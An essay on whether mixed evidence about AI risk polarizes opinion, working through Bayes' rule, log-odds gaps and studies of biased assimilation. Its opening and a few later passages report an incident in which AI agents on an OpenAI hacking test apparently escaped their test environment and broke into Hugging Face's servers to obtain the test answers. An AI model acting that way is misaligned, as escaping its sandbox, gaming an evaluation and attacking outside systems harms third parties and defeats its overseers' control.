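# Does Mixed Evidence Deepen the Split over AI Risk? Biased Assimilation and Rational Polarization

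## How to tell whether new evidence widens a disagreement

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander called this a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend, which is how people worried about AI catastrophe had long expected things to go wrong. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that "AIs aren't going rogue" and attributed the incident to a careless company and a hacking tool behaving as such tools normally do.

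Mixed evidence about AI risk may predictably push the two sides further apart. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study the general form of this effect under the name of belief polarization. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), a theoretical paper, describes polarization as occurring when people with access to the same information interpret it in ways that drive their beliefs further apart. It is hard to tell by observation whether this has happened, because a disagreement can grow on one scale and stay the same on another, and people who announce that an event proves them right may not have changed their minds at all.

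Alexander wrote that nothing about the incident was conceptually new or surprising, and Newport wrote that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. Someone who was nearly certain an event would occur cannot learn much when it does. If both men meant what they wrote, the incident should hardly have changed either man's view, and in their posts they were fitting it into views they already held. To know whether their disagreement grew, one would need a probability from each of them before July and another after it.

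### Who disagrees, and about what

The dispute is over whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and lasting. The concerned think this has a substantial probability, and the skeptics think it is very unlikely.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the modern approach to AI, personally puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page also lists Yoshua Bengio among the concerned, and Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng on the other side. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, are far more certain than Hinton. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, an essay critical of them, gives Yudkowsky's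 figure as 99.5% and Soares's as "above 95 percent."

The skeptics may still think AI is important. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, and rejects only the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent species. Someone can also doubt the industry's claims without being a skeptic in this sense. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype, agreed in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI's report read like marketing, but still thought the break-in should be a wake-up call.

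In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups of 11 people, chosen for their strong disagreement about existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between their forecasts. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the claim is worded. When the same groups were asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, under a broader definition that included major population declines and very low well-being, their medians were 30% and 40%. A comparison of beliefs before and after an event therefore has to keep the claim and the deadline the same, so that a change in the question isn't mistaken for a change in belief.

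### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 has no bearing on it. The ratio does not depend directly on how surprising the evidence is, so an astonishing event has a ratio of 1 if it would be just as astonishing in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one.

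Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, because the claim has one chance of being true for every four of being false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior is the probability after the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so if people agree on the likelihood ratios, the evidence shifts their log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started. The distance between two people on this scale, their log-odds gap, then stays constant.

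Evidence about AI is usually mixed, meaning that some findings favor a claim and others oppose it. Suppose one finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 and another has a ratio of 1/3. If the two are independent, their ratios multiply to 1, so anyone who accepts both ratios ends up as confident in the claim as before. If two people move further apart after seeing these findings, at least one of them did not use those ratios.

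On one reading, the Hugging Face incident was mixed evidence, because an AI system attacked an outside company that its developers had not meant it to touch, but the harm was mild. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander grants both facts in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. He gives the mildness of the harm almost no weight, arguing that a mild first cough does not make a cancer less serious. A reader who is reassured by the mild harm can agree with him on everything that happened and still assign that harm a different likelihood ratio.

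Evidence is ambiguous when the right response to it is uncertain. A missing fact alone does not make it ambiguous. For example, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. If he was right, the incident could not show that such training fails. A reader who does not know whether he was right can still estimate how probable the incident was in each case and weight the two estimates by how likely each case is. The evidence is ambiguous if, after doing this, the reader still cannot tell whether the resulting probability is the one the evidence supports.

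### Divergence, convergence and parallel updating

After two people see the same evidence, three things can happen to the distance between them.

Two people can diverge, moving in opposite directions and ending further apart. *Belief patterns with information processing* quotes a strict definition, in which the person with the stronger belief in the claim strengthens it and the person with the weaker belief weakens it. The paper's own looser definition also includes cases where the two trade places. The strict version suits the AI dispute better, since the worry there is that each camp becomes more convinced of the view it already holds. When both people become surer of opposed views, the divergence is polarization in the full sense. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 20% both think it will probably not happen, so their opposed views are about whether the chance is large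 enough to matter.

The two sides can converge without either conceding. If a skeptic learns something from an accident that a concerned person had fully expected, only the skeptic's view changes. Alexander claimed roughly the concerned person's position when he wrote that he found it hard to "inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this."

The gap can also persist when both people update in the same direction, which is called parallel updating. If they agree on the likelihood ratio, their log-odds gap does not change. If they agree only on the direction, the gap can widen. For example, if a skeptic assigns a finding a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a concerned person assigns it 3, both become more worried, but the concerned person's log-odds rise more.

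All of this assumes that the two people saw the same evidence, which happens less often than it sounds. In the model of *Belief patterns with information processing*, two people who receive the same signal can polarize only if one takes in just its first component and the other takes in all of it. Otherwise they update in the same direction. In the Hugging Face incident, the headlines were the obvious first component, and the rest included the fact that OpenAI had switched off guardrails for the test. Someone who read only the headlines and someone who read OpenAI's statement had access to the same information but took in different evidence.

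### A worked example

In an invented example, a skeptic gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned person gives it 20%. Both agree that a new finding is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

The skeptic's odds go from 1:999 to 3:999, which is a probability of about 0.3%. The concerned person's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. The gap between their probabilities more than doubles, from 19.9 to 42.6 percentage points, even though they agreed completely about what the finding meant. The concerned person's odds are about 250 times the skeptic's both before and after the finding, which is a gap of 5.5 in natural logarithms.

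The table sets this case, in its first two rows, beside three variations.

| What happens | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| Both use a ratio of 3 | 0.3% | 42.9% | 42.6 | 5.5 |
| Both use a ratio of 1/3 | 0.03% | 7.7% | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Skeptic uses 1/3, concerned person uses 3 | 0.03% | 42.9% | 42.8 | 7.7 |
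| Skeptic uses 3, concerned person uses 1 | 0.3% | 20% | 19.7 | 4.4 |

In the second row, two people read a finding identically, and the gap between them is 42.6 percentage points. In the fourth, they read it in opposite ways and diverge, but the gap is 42.8 points, a difference too small for any survey to detect. Someone who saw only the gap couldn't tell whether the two people were reasoning alike or had split over what the finding meant. In the third row, the percentage-point gap makes it seem that the shared reassuring finding brought them together, but in log-odds they disagree exactly as much as before.

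The gap in percentage points can grow even when two people are moving toward agreement. Suppose the same two people keep receiving independent findings, each with an accepted ratio of 3. After four findings, the skeptic is at 7.5% and the concerned person is at 95%, a gap of about 88 points. After eight, the skeptic is at 87% and the concerned person is above 99.9%, a gap of 13 points. The log-odds gap is 5.5 throughout.

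Dividing one probability by the other gives yet another answer. In the original example, the concerned person's probability is 200 times the skeptic's before the finding and about 143 times afterwards, so by this measure the disagreement shrank.

### What a claim of polarization has to specify

The right measure depends on the purpose. Percentage points matter for decisions, because the expected harm from a catastrophe rises in proportion to its probability. A person who goes from 20% to 43% has reason to pay about twice as much to prevent it, and may well disagree more with the skeptic over policy even though they agree about the evidence. Log-odds are better for finding out whether people handle evidence differently, which is the issue in most arguments about bias. They also show how much people in the same camp disagree. Someone at 50%, a little below Hinton's figure, and Yudkowsky at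 99.5% are 5.3 apart in log-odds, nearly as far as the invented skeptic and concerned person.

To check the claim that "the incident polarized the debate", we need to know how polarization is measured and which questions it concerns, alone or in combination. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows why the choice of questions matters, using a model of people who learn about several questions at once from public information. Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can move apart on every individual question and stay apart. But some patterns that involve combinations of questions are either impossible for them or short-lived. One is moving apart both on the chance that every answer is the lowest possible and on the chance that every answer is the highest possible. A researcher who found that pattern would have reason to look for a non-Bayesian explanation, whereas a split on each question alone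 would not show whether anyone was reasoning badly.

*Bayesian Polarization* also separates beliefs from positions. A position on pausing AI development might combine a belief about how capable the systems will become with a belief about how hard they will be to control. Depending on how people combine their beliefs, the beliefs can polarize while the positions do not. A poll on a pause is therefore weak evidence of how an incident changed anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

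Four accounts differ on how mixed evidence affects a divided public. According to the biased processing account, people judge evidence stronger when it fits their prior view and weaker when it does not (psychologists call this biased assimilation), so each camp becomes more confident after seeing the same findings. According to the parallel updating account, people move in the direction the evidence points whatever their priors, so the gap between them remains. A third account holds that two people can reason faultlessly and still diverge because they differ in a background belief, which is a belief about something other than the disputed claim that determines how the evidence bears on that claim. According to the fourth, ambiguous evidence can make rational people diverge in predictable directions.

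## The case that people read mixed evidence as support for their own view

The best-known evidence for the biased processing account comes from an experiment on the death penalty by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, they proposed that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their view at face value and examine evidence against it critically.

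### The death penalty experiment

The three psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates on whether they favored the death penalty, whether they believed it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose answers were strong and consistent. Each student read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it does not.

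Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment, describe its procedure. Students first received a card with only the result of one study, and reported on scales from -8 to 8 how much it had changed their views. A second card described the study's method, then gave criticisms of the study and the researchers' replies. The students then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, explained their answers in writing, and again reported how much their views had changed. They then repeated these steps for a study with the opposite result.

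In Guess and Coppock's version of the materials, one study compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. The death-penalty state had the higher rate in eight pairs. Critics objected that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result, and the researchers answered with a new set in which the death-penalty state had the higher rate in seven. A reasonable person could find this evidence fairly persuasive or rather weak. The 1979 experimenters also varied which research method went with which conclusion, so the students' preferences can't have come from one method being better.

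Supporters rated the conduct of the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than that of the anti-deterrence study, while opponents favored the anti-deterrence study by 1.8. The gaps in how convincing they found the studies were 3.2 points for supporters and 2.2 for opponents. Opponents rated the conduct of both studies below zero, giving the anti-deterrence study -0.3 and the other -2.1, so their bias looks more like harshness toward the study that contradicted them than generosity toward the one that agreed with them.

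The table shows how far the students said their support for the death penalty had moved. A plus sign means toward the death penalty.

| Stage and study | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result card only, pro-deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result card only, anti-deterrence | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Result cards, both studies | +0.6 | -0.5 |
| After details and criticisms, pro-deterrence | +0.8 | -0.9 |
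| After details and criticisms, anti-deterrence | +0.7 | -0.8 |
| After details and criticisms, both studies | +1.5 | -1.7 |

After reading the result cards alone, both groups moved in the direction of each finding. Each group moved more when the finding supported its own view, so after both cards the groups were already slightly further apart. The large split came after they read the details and criticisms. By then, supporters reported that a study showing no deterrence had moved them 0.7 points toward the death penalty, and opponents reported that a study showing deterrence had moved them 0.9 points away from it. Their beliefs about deterrence followed the same pattern.

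At the first stage, the students discounted findings against their view, which amounts to using a likelihood ratio closer to 1 but still on the correct side of it. At the second stage, they reversed such findings, treating them as evidence for their view. Someone who discounts opposing evidence still learns from it. Discounting therefore makes two people diverge only when the evidence is mixed, whereas reversal makes them diverge after a single finding.

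The biased ratings have been replicated. When Guess and Coppock gave the same task to 118 people online in 2014, supporters rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted than the other by 3.2 points, and opponents did the same by 2.8. The evidence that people changed their minds is weaker, because the students were judging how much their own views had changed, and Guess and Coppock report that no replication comparing attitudes measured before and after has found polarization.

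### Why uncongenial arguments look weaker

Lord and his colleagues inferred the unequal scrutiny from the ratings, and Edwards and Smith tried to observe it in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. The reader accepts the argument more or less as it stands if its conclusion fits those beliefs, but deliberately searches memory for material against it if the conclusion conflicts with them. Whatever the reader finds lowers their rating of the argument. The reader need not be dishonest, since the bias comes from searching harder in one case than in the other.

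In their first experiment, 54 University of Michigan students read 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, including the death penalty, abortion and adoption by gay couples. They had stated their opinions four to six weeks earlier. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion, for example that executions risk killing innocent people, so the death penalty should end. The students were told to rate how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and to ignore whether they agreed with it.

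On five of the seven issues, students judged the argument that conflicted with their view about half as strong as the one that agreed with it, and spent significantly longer reading it. They then had three minutes to list their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue. On the same five issues, they wrote more refutations when the conclusion conflicted with their views. The effect did not appear for the execution of murderers under 16 or for random alcohol checks on drivers, two of the issues they felt they knew least about.

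Edwards and Smith's second experiment gave a single argument against the death penalty to 85 Brown University students, all with middling scores on a test of knowledge about the subject. Those who disagreed with the argument listed 5.21 thoughts on average, and those who agreed listed 3.45. This difference counts against the simpler explanation that people mostly recall arguments for their own side because they remember more of them. If that were the reason, both groups should have listed about the same number of thoughts. Strong feelings made the bias worse. Among students who disagreed with the argument, those with more emotional conviction rated it lower, wrote more refutations, and more often repeated the same point in different words.

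Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that participants similarly argued against arguments they disagreed with on affirmative action and gun control. When participants could choose what to read, they sought out sources that shared their views. Their attitudes became more extreme, especially among those whose views were strongest to begin with.

Some of this unequal scrutiny may be sensible. Edwards and Smith point out that checking an argument takes effort, and that an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake. A psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect will look for a fault in the procedure, but probably won't if the effect turns up as expected. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) likewise notes that some biases in reading research are consistent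 with good reasoning. But repeating an objection does not make it stronger, and unequal scrutiny is only as reasonable as the belief that prompts it. A reader who looks for flaws mainly in studies that contradict their view will find them mainly there, and needs to allow for this before concluding that the other side does worse research.

If unequal searching causes the bias, getting people to search on both sides should help more than asking them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more noticeable.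 In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the request for fairness did.

This is good evidence that ill will is not the main problem. People who already think they are being fair have little to change when asked to be fair, but they may well not have considered what they would think of a study if it had come out the other way. The result doesn't show that the correction lasts or that people use it without prompting.

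### How large the bias is, and whether it is irrational

The effect is usually smaller than the 1979 death penalty experiment suggests. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with 18,815 American participants in total, that compared how people evaluated closely matched information when it suited their politics and when it did not. The average correlation between whether the information suited people's politics and how favorably they evaluated it was 0.245, which means that political fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in evaluations. The 1979 experiment, which used 48 students chosen for their strong views, had a correlation of 0.643, the second highest of the 51.

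Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. In the 16 experiments that used scientific information, the figure was 0.268, so presenting the material as research does not seem to have reduced the bias. The true average may be lower, because the 42 published experiments averaged 0.266 and the nine unpublished ones 0.139, although other checks found no publication bias. The effect also varies widely. Ditto and colleagues estimated that in 95% of such experiments, past or future, the true correlation would lie between almost zero and 0.49.

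These figures measure how people evaluate information but don't directly measure whether people polarize. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that measured only general attitudes, such as support for capital punishment after reading a study of it, because rational differences in prior belief could too easily explain the results.

The main objection to this line of research is that prior beliefs can also explain the ratings. Suppose a reader thinks that any study of deterrence has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case it finds the truth, and a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case its result is a coin toss. The reader is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder. If a study finds deterrence, the reader should conclude by Bayes' rule that there is an 81% chance the study was sound. If the same study had found no deterrence, the reader should put that chance at 32%. A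 rational reader would therefore rate identical methods very differently depending on the result, as the students did.

But this reader would not polarize. For anyone who shares the reader's view of how reliable such studies are, a pro-deterrence result has a probability of 85% if the death penalty deters murder and 15% if it does not, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. An anti-deterrence result has the inverse ratio, so after one study of each kind the reader is exactly as confident as before, despite thinking that one of the studies was probably bad. Guess and Coppock, citing Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias* (1999), make the general point that people can rate evidence as poor and still update on it.

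Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind are very hard to rule out. They argue that matching the materials, and asking about the quality of the information rather than its conclusion, makes them less plausible. But in the invented example, the methods match perfectly and the question is about quality, and the ratings still differ. Edwards and Smith have a better answer, because they asked only whether a conclusion followed from its premise, and confidence in the conclusion should affect that judgment much less. Even so, someone who knows a strong argument for the other side might reasonably say that one premise isn't enough to support the conclusion.

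Reversal is much harder to explain in this way. The 1979 supporters said they became more confident in deterrence after a study that found none, but no rational reader would do so under the example's assumptions. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation, though their case needs different assumptions.

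*Confronting Core Issues* looked for reversal on the issues that mattered most to each participant, where it should be easiest to find. The experimenters used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. They detected polarization when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, but not when the tone was milder. Such arguments differ from a mixed set of findings, but the result suggests that people who harden their views may be reacting to hostility more than to evidence.

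### What the account predicts for experts on AI

Apart from Scott Plous's work on technological breakdowns, these experiments mostly concern political questions, and most of the participants were students or members of the public. Expertise is unlikely to remove the bias entirely. Edwards and Smith note that scientists also scrutinize unwelcome results more closely, and knowing more about a subject helps people find more objections. But an expert's prior may rest on years of relevant work, so the extra scrutiny is also more likely to be justified.

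If this account is right, people in both camps would be more critical of AI research that challenges their view. A skeptic of AI risk would look hard for faults in a study where a model deceives its testers, perhaps in the wording of the prompts, but let a reassuring study pass. A researcher concerned about AI risk would do the reverse. Each objection may be correct, so a critic would show bias by ignoring the same weakness in a study that supports their own view.

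The account also predicts that detail widens the split. Experts who see only the headline result should move in the same direction, as the students did after the first card. The split should grow among those who go on to read the methods, criticisms and replies, as experts ought to.

Even moderate discounting would have large effects if it continued. Suppose the invented skeptic at 0.1% and the concerned person at 20% see two independent findings, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. Each accepts the finding that supports their view and discounts the other, so the concerned person uses 1/1.5 instead of 1/3 and the skeptic uses 1.5 instead of 3. The concerned person's odds double, raising their probability to 33%, and the skeptic's odds halve, lowering theirs to 0.05%. The gap between their log-odds grows from 5.5 to 6.9. Ten such pairs would take the concerned person to 99.6% and the skeptic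 to about one in a million, even though the evidence is exactly balanced at face value. Many informed people hold views between these extremes, so experts seem unlikely to discount this heavily every time.

One could test whether AI experts are biased in the relevant sense by giving both camps two opposing findings, whose methods they had agreed in advance were equally reliable, and recording each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe before and after. Experts who merely distrust surprising studies would rate the two findings differently but keep their original estimate, while those who discount unwelcome evidence would become more confident in their original view.

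## The case that evidence moves both sides the same way

In the 1979 death penalty experiment, the evidence for polarization came from students' own reports of how their views had changed. Critics object that people may be poor judges of how far they have moved, and that every student read the same mixed evidence, leaving no comparison group that had read something else. Researchers who addressed these problems mostly found that evidence moves supporters and opponents in the same direction.

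### Reported change and measured change

People who report a change of view have to remember what they used to think. Someone who has just written an essay defending a position may feel surer of it and report a change that didn't happen. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, checked for this by measuring people's attitudes before and after, as well as asking them how their views had changed.

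In *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence* (Barber, 2012), participants rated their attitude to the death penalty or affirmative action on a scale from -50 to 50, read arguments for both sides, said how far their attitude had moved, and then rated it again. Those with extreme views generally said they had become more extreme, and moderates said they had become less so. But a comparison of the two ratings showed no polarization among the extreme participants, while the moderates had become more extreme. On affirmative action, participants did not even report polarizing.

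Two effects could also each hide a small polarization in before-and-after scores. A person who starts at 45 can move outward by only five points. People selected for extreme answers tend to give slightly milder ones the second time, because chance plays some part in any extreme answer.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted a shift from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but not a shift from neutral to moderate. They found that genuine polarization did occur after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They also argued that people's attitudes change because they think about the issue, not because of the new evidence. If they are right, an AI accident could harden some people's views just by getting them to think about AI, whatever the accident showed.

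By contrast, an experiment by Harton and Latané (1997), which Barber also describes, found that reading mixed evidence made attitudes more extreme. Participants rated issues such as school vouchers twice. Between the ratings, some read mixed evidence, some only thought about the issues, and others did neither. Thinking alone did not make attitudes more extreme. This result is a problem for the critics because the experiment had both before-and-after scores and a comparison group. It also qualifies Guess and Coppock's statement that no replication with such scores has found polarization, although Harton and Latané used different issues and their experiment may not count as a replication. The effect was larger among people who had at first considered the issues less important, so some of them may have been forming a view for the first time, unlike AI experts who have held a position for years.

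### Three experiments with randomly assigned evidence

The effect of a piece of evidence on someone is the difference between the view they hold after reading it and the view they would have held otherwise. Nobody can observe both views, but if chance decides who reads what, the average difference between the groups shows the average effect. Guess and Coppock used this approach in three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They surveyed people's views, randomly chose what each person would see, and surveyed them again. They define backlash as a move away from the direction of the evidence, which the students in the 1979 experiment reported after reading the details of unwelcome studies.

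The first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw either no graphs or graphs from an invented study that linked strict gun laws to less gun violence or to more. In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, watched two videos about the minimum wage. The videos were both in favor of raising it, both against, one of each, or neutral. In the third experiment, 686 Mechanical Turk workers read two invented reports in the 1979 format. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, increased it, or had no clear effect. The last two participant counts come from *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper.

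The table shows the estimated effects on one measure from each experiment. A plus sign means more support for stricter gun laws, a higher preferred wage, or a stronger belief that the death penalty reduces crime.

| Measure | Camp | Evidence for their view | Evidence against their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws, percentage points | Supporters | +1 | -7 |
| | Opponents | -3 | +2 |
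| Preferred minimum wage | Supporters | +$1.40 | -$1.70 |
| | Opponents | -$0.70 | +$0.60 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime, seven-point scale | Supporters | +0.12 | -0.36 |
| | Opponents | -0.20 | +0.31 |

The gun control figures compare people who saw graphs with people who saw none. The wage figures compare people who watched two videos on the same side with people who watched one on each side. The death penalty figures are the effect of each additional report on one side.

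All twelve estimates are in the direction of the evidence, though five are not statistically significant at the 5% level, including three of the four on gun control. On a broader scale of gun policy views, the graphs had no detectable effect on either side. Guess and Coppock report that, across two measures from each experiment, 23 of 24 estimates were in the expected direction and 11 were significant. The 24 are not independent, since many come from the same people, but widespread backlash would have produced more exceptions.

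The table is also some evidence against the milder bias of discounting. If people discounted unwelcome evidence, it should have moved them less than welcome evidence did, but it moved them about as much or more. On the death penalty, the scale may partly explain this, since a supporter who starts at 6 out of 7 has more room to fall than to rise. That explanation is less plausible for the minimum wage, where people could enter any amount from $0 to $25.

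Beliefs moved more evenly than policy attitudes. When the evidence went from two reports against the death penalty to two in its favor, both camps' belief in its effectiveness shifted by about one point. Support for the death penalty shifted by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents, many of whom may object to executions whether or not they reduce crime.

The minimum wage and death penalty effects lasted at least ten days, though they weakened somewhat. Coppock's (2016) dissertation reports the same pattern across 20 experiments and finds no subgroup that moved away from the information. Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Guess and Coppock do cite an exception. Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues found that correcting vaccine myths can make people who are wary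 of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and they later replicated the result.

### The 1979 experiment repeated

The 118 people whose biased ratings matched those of 1979 were the group in the death penalty experiment that received one report on each side. Like the 1979 students, they said they had become more convinced of their own view.

The 1979 students mostly reported polarizing after they had read the methods and criticisms, but in the replication, after reading only the results, supporters said they had moved 3.1 points toward the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it. After they read the details, the shifts were 2.6 and 3.1 points. This counts against the prediction that experts split mainly because they read beyond the headline.

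But compared with the 112 people who read two inconclusive reports, these 118, who read two opposing reports, believed more strongly that the death penalty reduces crime. The difference was 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. The difference among supporters is not statistically significant by itself, but there is no sign that mixed evidence pushed the two sides apart.

In their appendix, Guess and Coppock say their conclusion differs from that of the 1979 study mainly because that study had no control condition. When they compared randomly assigned groups, even people's own reports of how their views had changed showed movement toward the evidence. This is probably because supporters tend to say they have become more supportive whatever they read, but say so less after unfavorable reports. All the groups share this tendency, so comparing them cancels it out and leaves the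 effect of the evidence.

This comparison can't rule out a small split. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of a little under half a point, on the seven-point scale, for the difference between the two camps' shifts. The comparison group also read inconclusive reports rather than nothing, and some readers may have taken these as a sign that the death penalty does not work.

In the minimum wage experiment, some participants watched only neutral videos. Compared with them, people who saw one video on each side preferred a higher wage, by $0.60 among opponents and $0.49 among supporters. But one of the four mixed pairings, the one with two older presenters, significantly widened the spread of opinion. The preferred wage had a standard deviation of $4.28 in that group and $2.77 in the neutral group. Guess and Coppock note that this could happen if everyone moved in the direction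 of the evidence but some moved further than others. That would leave people further apart without any backlash.

### How a study can persuade someone who thinks it is poor

The invented reader who was 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder put the chance that an anti-deterrence study was sound at 32%. By Bayes' rule, the study should still lower this reader's confidence in deterrence to about 61%. A second reader, who starts at 10% and has the same view of how reliable such studies generally are, would put the chance that the study was sound at 81% and drop to about 2%. The two readers disagree sharply about the study's quality, but they use the same likelihood ratio, so their log-odds fall by the same amount.

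The first reader updates because a study that is probably flawed may still be right. If the reader were certain that the study was worthless, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader's view would not change. A low opinion of a study can reduce its effect to zero, but it cannot by itself make the study evidence for the opposite conclusion. Readers on both sides can therefore rate studies in a biased way and still update in the same direction.

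### Whether AI experts would respond the same way

Guess and Coppock's participants were members of the public, and experts may react differently. Taber and Lodge found polarization especially among the most politically sophisticated participants. Guess and Coppock found no reliable sign of backlash when they divided participants by strength of opinion, ideology or party, but they did not divide them by political knowledge. Benoît and Dubra predict that experts who disagree despite knowing the same mixed evidence will be especially likely to polarize when they see more of it, even if they are unbiased.

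Expertise does not seem to prevent biased evaluation. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said*, found that economists were biased by ideology and authority, even though 82% of them said people should judge a statement only by its content. But participants in the death penalty replication were also biased in their ratings, and the evidence still moved both camps' beliefs in the same direction. Researchers would have to measure changes in experts' beliefs to learn whether experts polarize.

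The experiments were also short. AI experts see many findings over several years, and a discount too small to detect after two reports could add up. But longer exposure doesn't necessarily divide people. *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of organized group discussions, reports no routine polarization and some slight moderation. Guess and Coppock suspect that evidence may drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, which fits the finding on vitriolic arguments in *Confronting Core Issues*. AI experts may therefore respond differently to the same result in a seminar than in an online quarrel.

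The most important difference is that it was obvious which side the reports and videos supported. Participants read what the researchers had concluded about the death penalty. The mild harm in the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, may reassure some people and not others. The experiments show how people respond when it is clear which side the evidence supports, but they show little about how people respond when that is in dispute. They are most relevant to AI findings that both camps have agreed in advance would count for or against catastrophe.

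Both objections to the 1979 experiment also apply to most claims about how AI news affects opinion. A commentator who says an incident confirmed their fears is reporting their own change of mind, and most experts will have heard of a widely covered incident. A researcher could avoid both problems by randomly choosing which of several little-known findings each expert reads, then comparing probability estimates within each camp.

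### Why the split would persist

If AI experts update in parallel, a finding that both camps consider worrying should raise the skeptics' estimates of risk as well as those of the concerned. A fall in the skeptics' estimates would count against this account. The two camps could stay far apart even if the account is correct, because parallel updates leave the gap between their log-odds unchanged.

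Five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the invented skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to about 20%, where the concerned person started, and would raise the concerned person's estimate to above 98%. Five equally strong reassuring findings would lower the concerned person's estimate to about 0.1% and the skeptic's to roughly one in 240,000.

The two can still come to agree on what to do. If both would support a pause once they put the probability of catastrophe above 10%, the skeptic would support one after the fifth worrying finding, even though their log-odds would be as far apart as at the start.

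## The case that different background beliefs make divergence rational

People who agree on which view a finding supports update in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people who bring different assumptions to the same evidence can move further apart without either reasoning badly.

Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is in the stronger position. They also agree about what good chess looks like. But Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the better player, while Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better. Learning which color Smith was playing would end this part of their disagreement.

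### When two people must move the same way

If the evidence depends only on whether the disputed claim is true, and two people agree on how probable the evidence is in each case, they have the same likelihood ratio and must shift their beliefs in the same direction.

In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the same three authors gave a short proof. If b1 and b2 stand for the two people's background beliefs, the two move in opposite directions when

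[P(E | H, b1) − P(E | not-H, b1)] × [P(E | H, b2) − P(E | not-H, b2)] < 0

If background beliefs don't affect how probable the evidence is once we know whether H is true, the two brackets are equal, so their product is a square and cannot be negative.

The same proof rules out two people moving toward each other from opposite directions. Many psychologists have called divergence irrational while accepting that mixed evidence should draw people toward the middle. Jern and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent, because a situation that allows either also allows the other.

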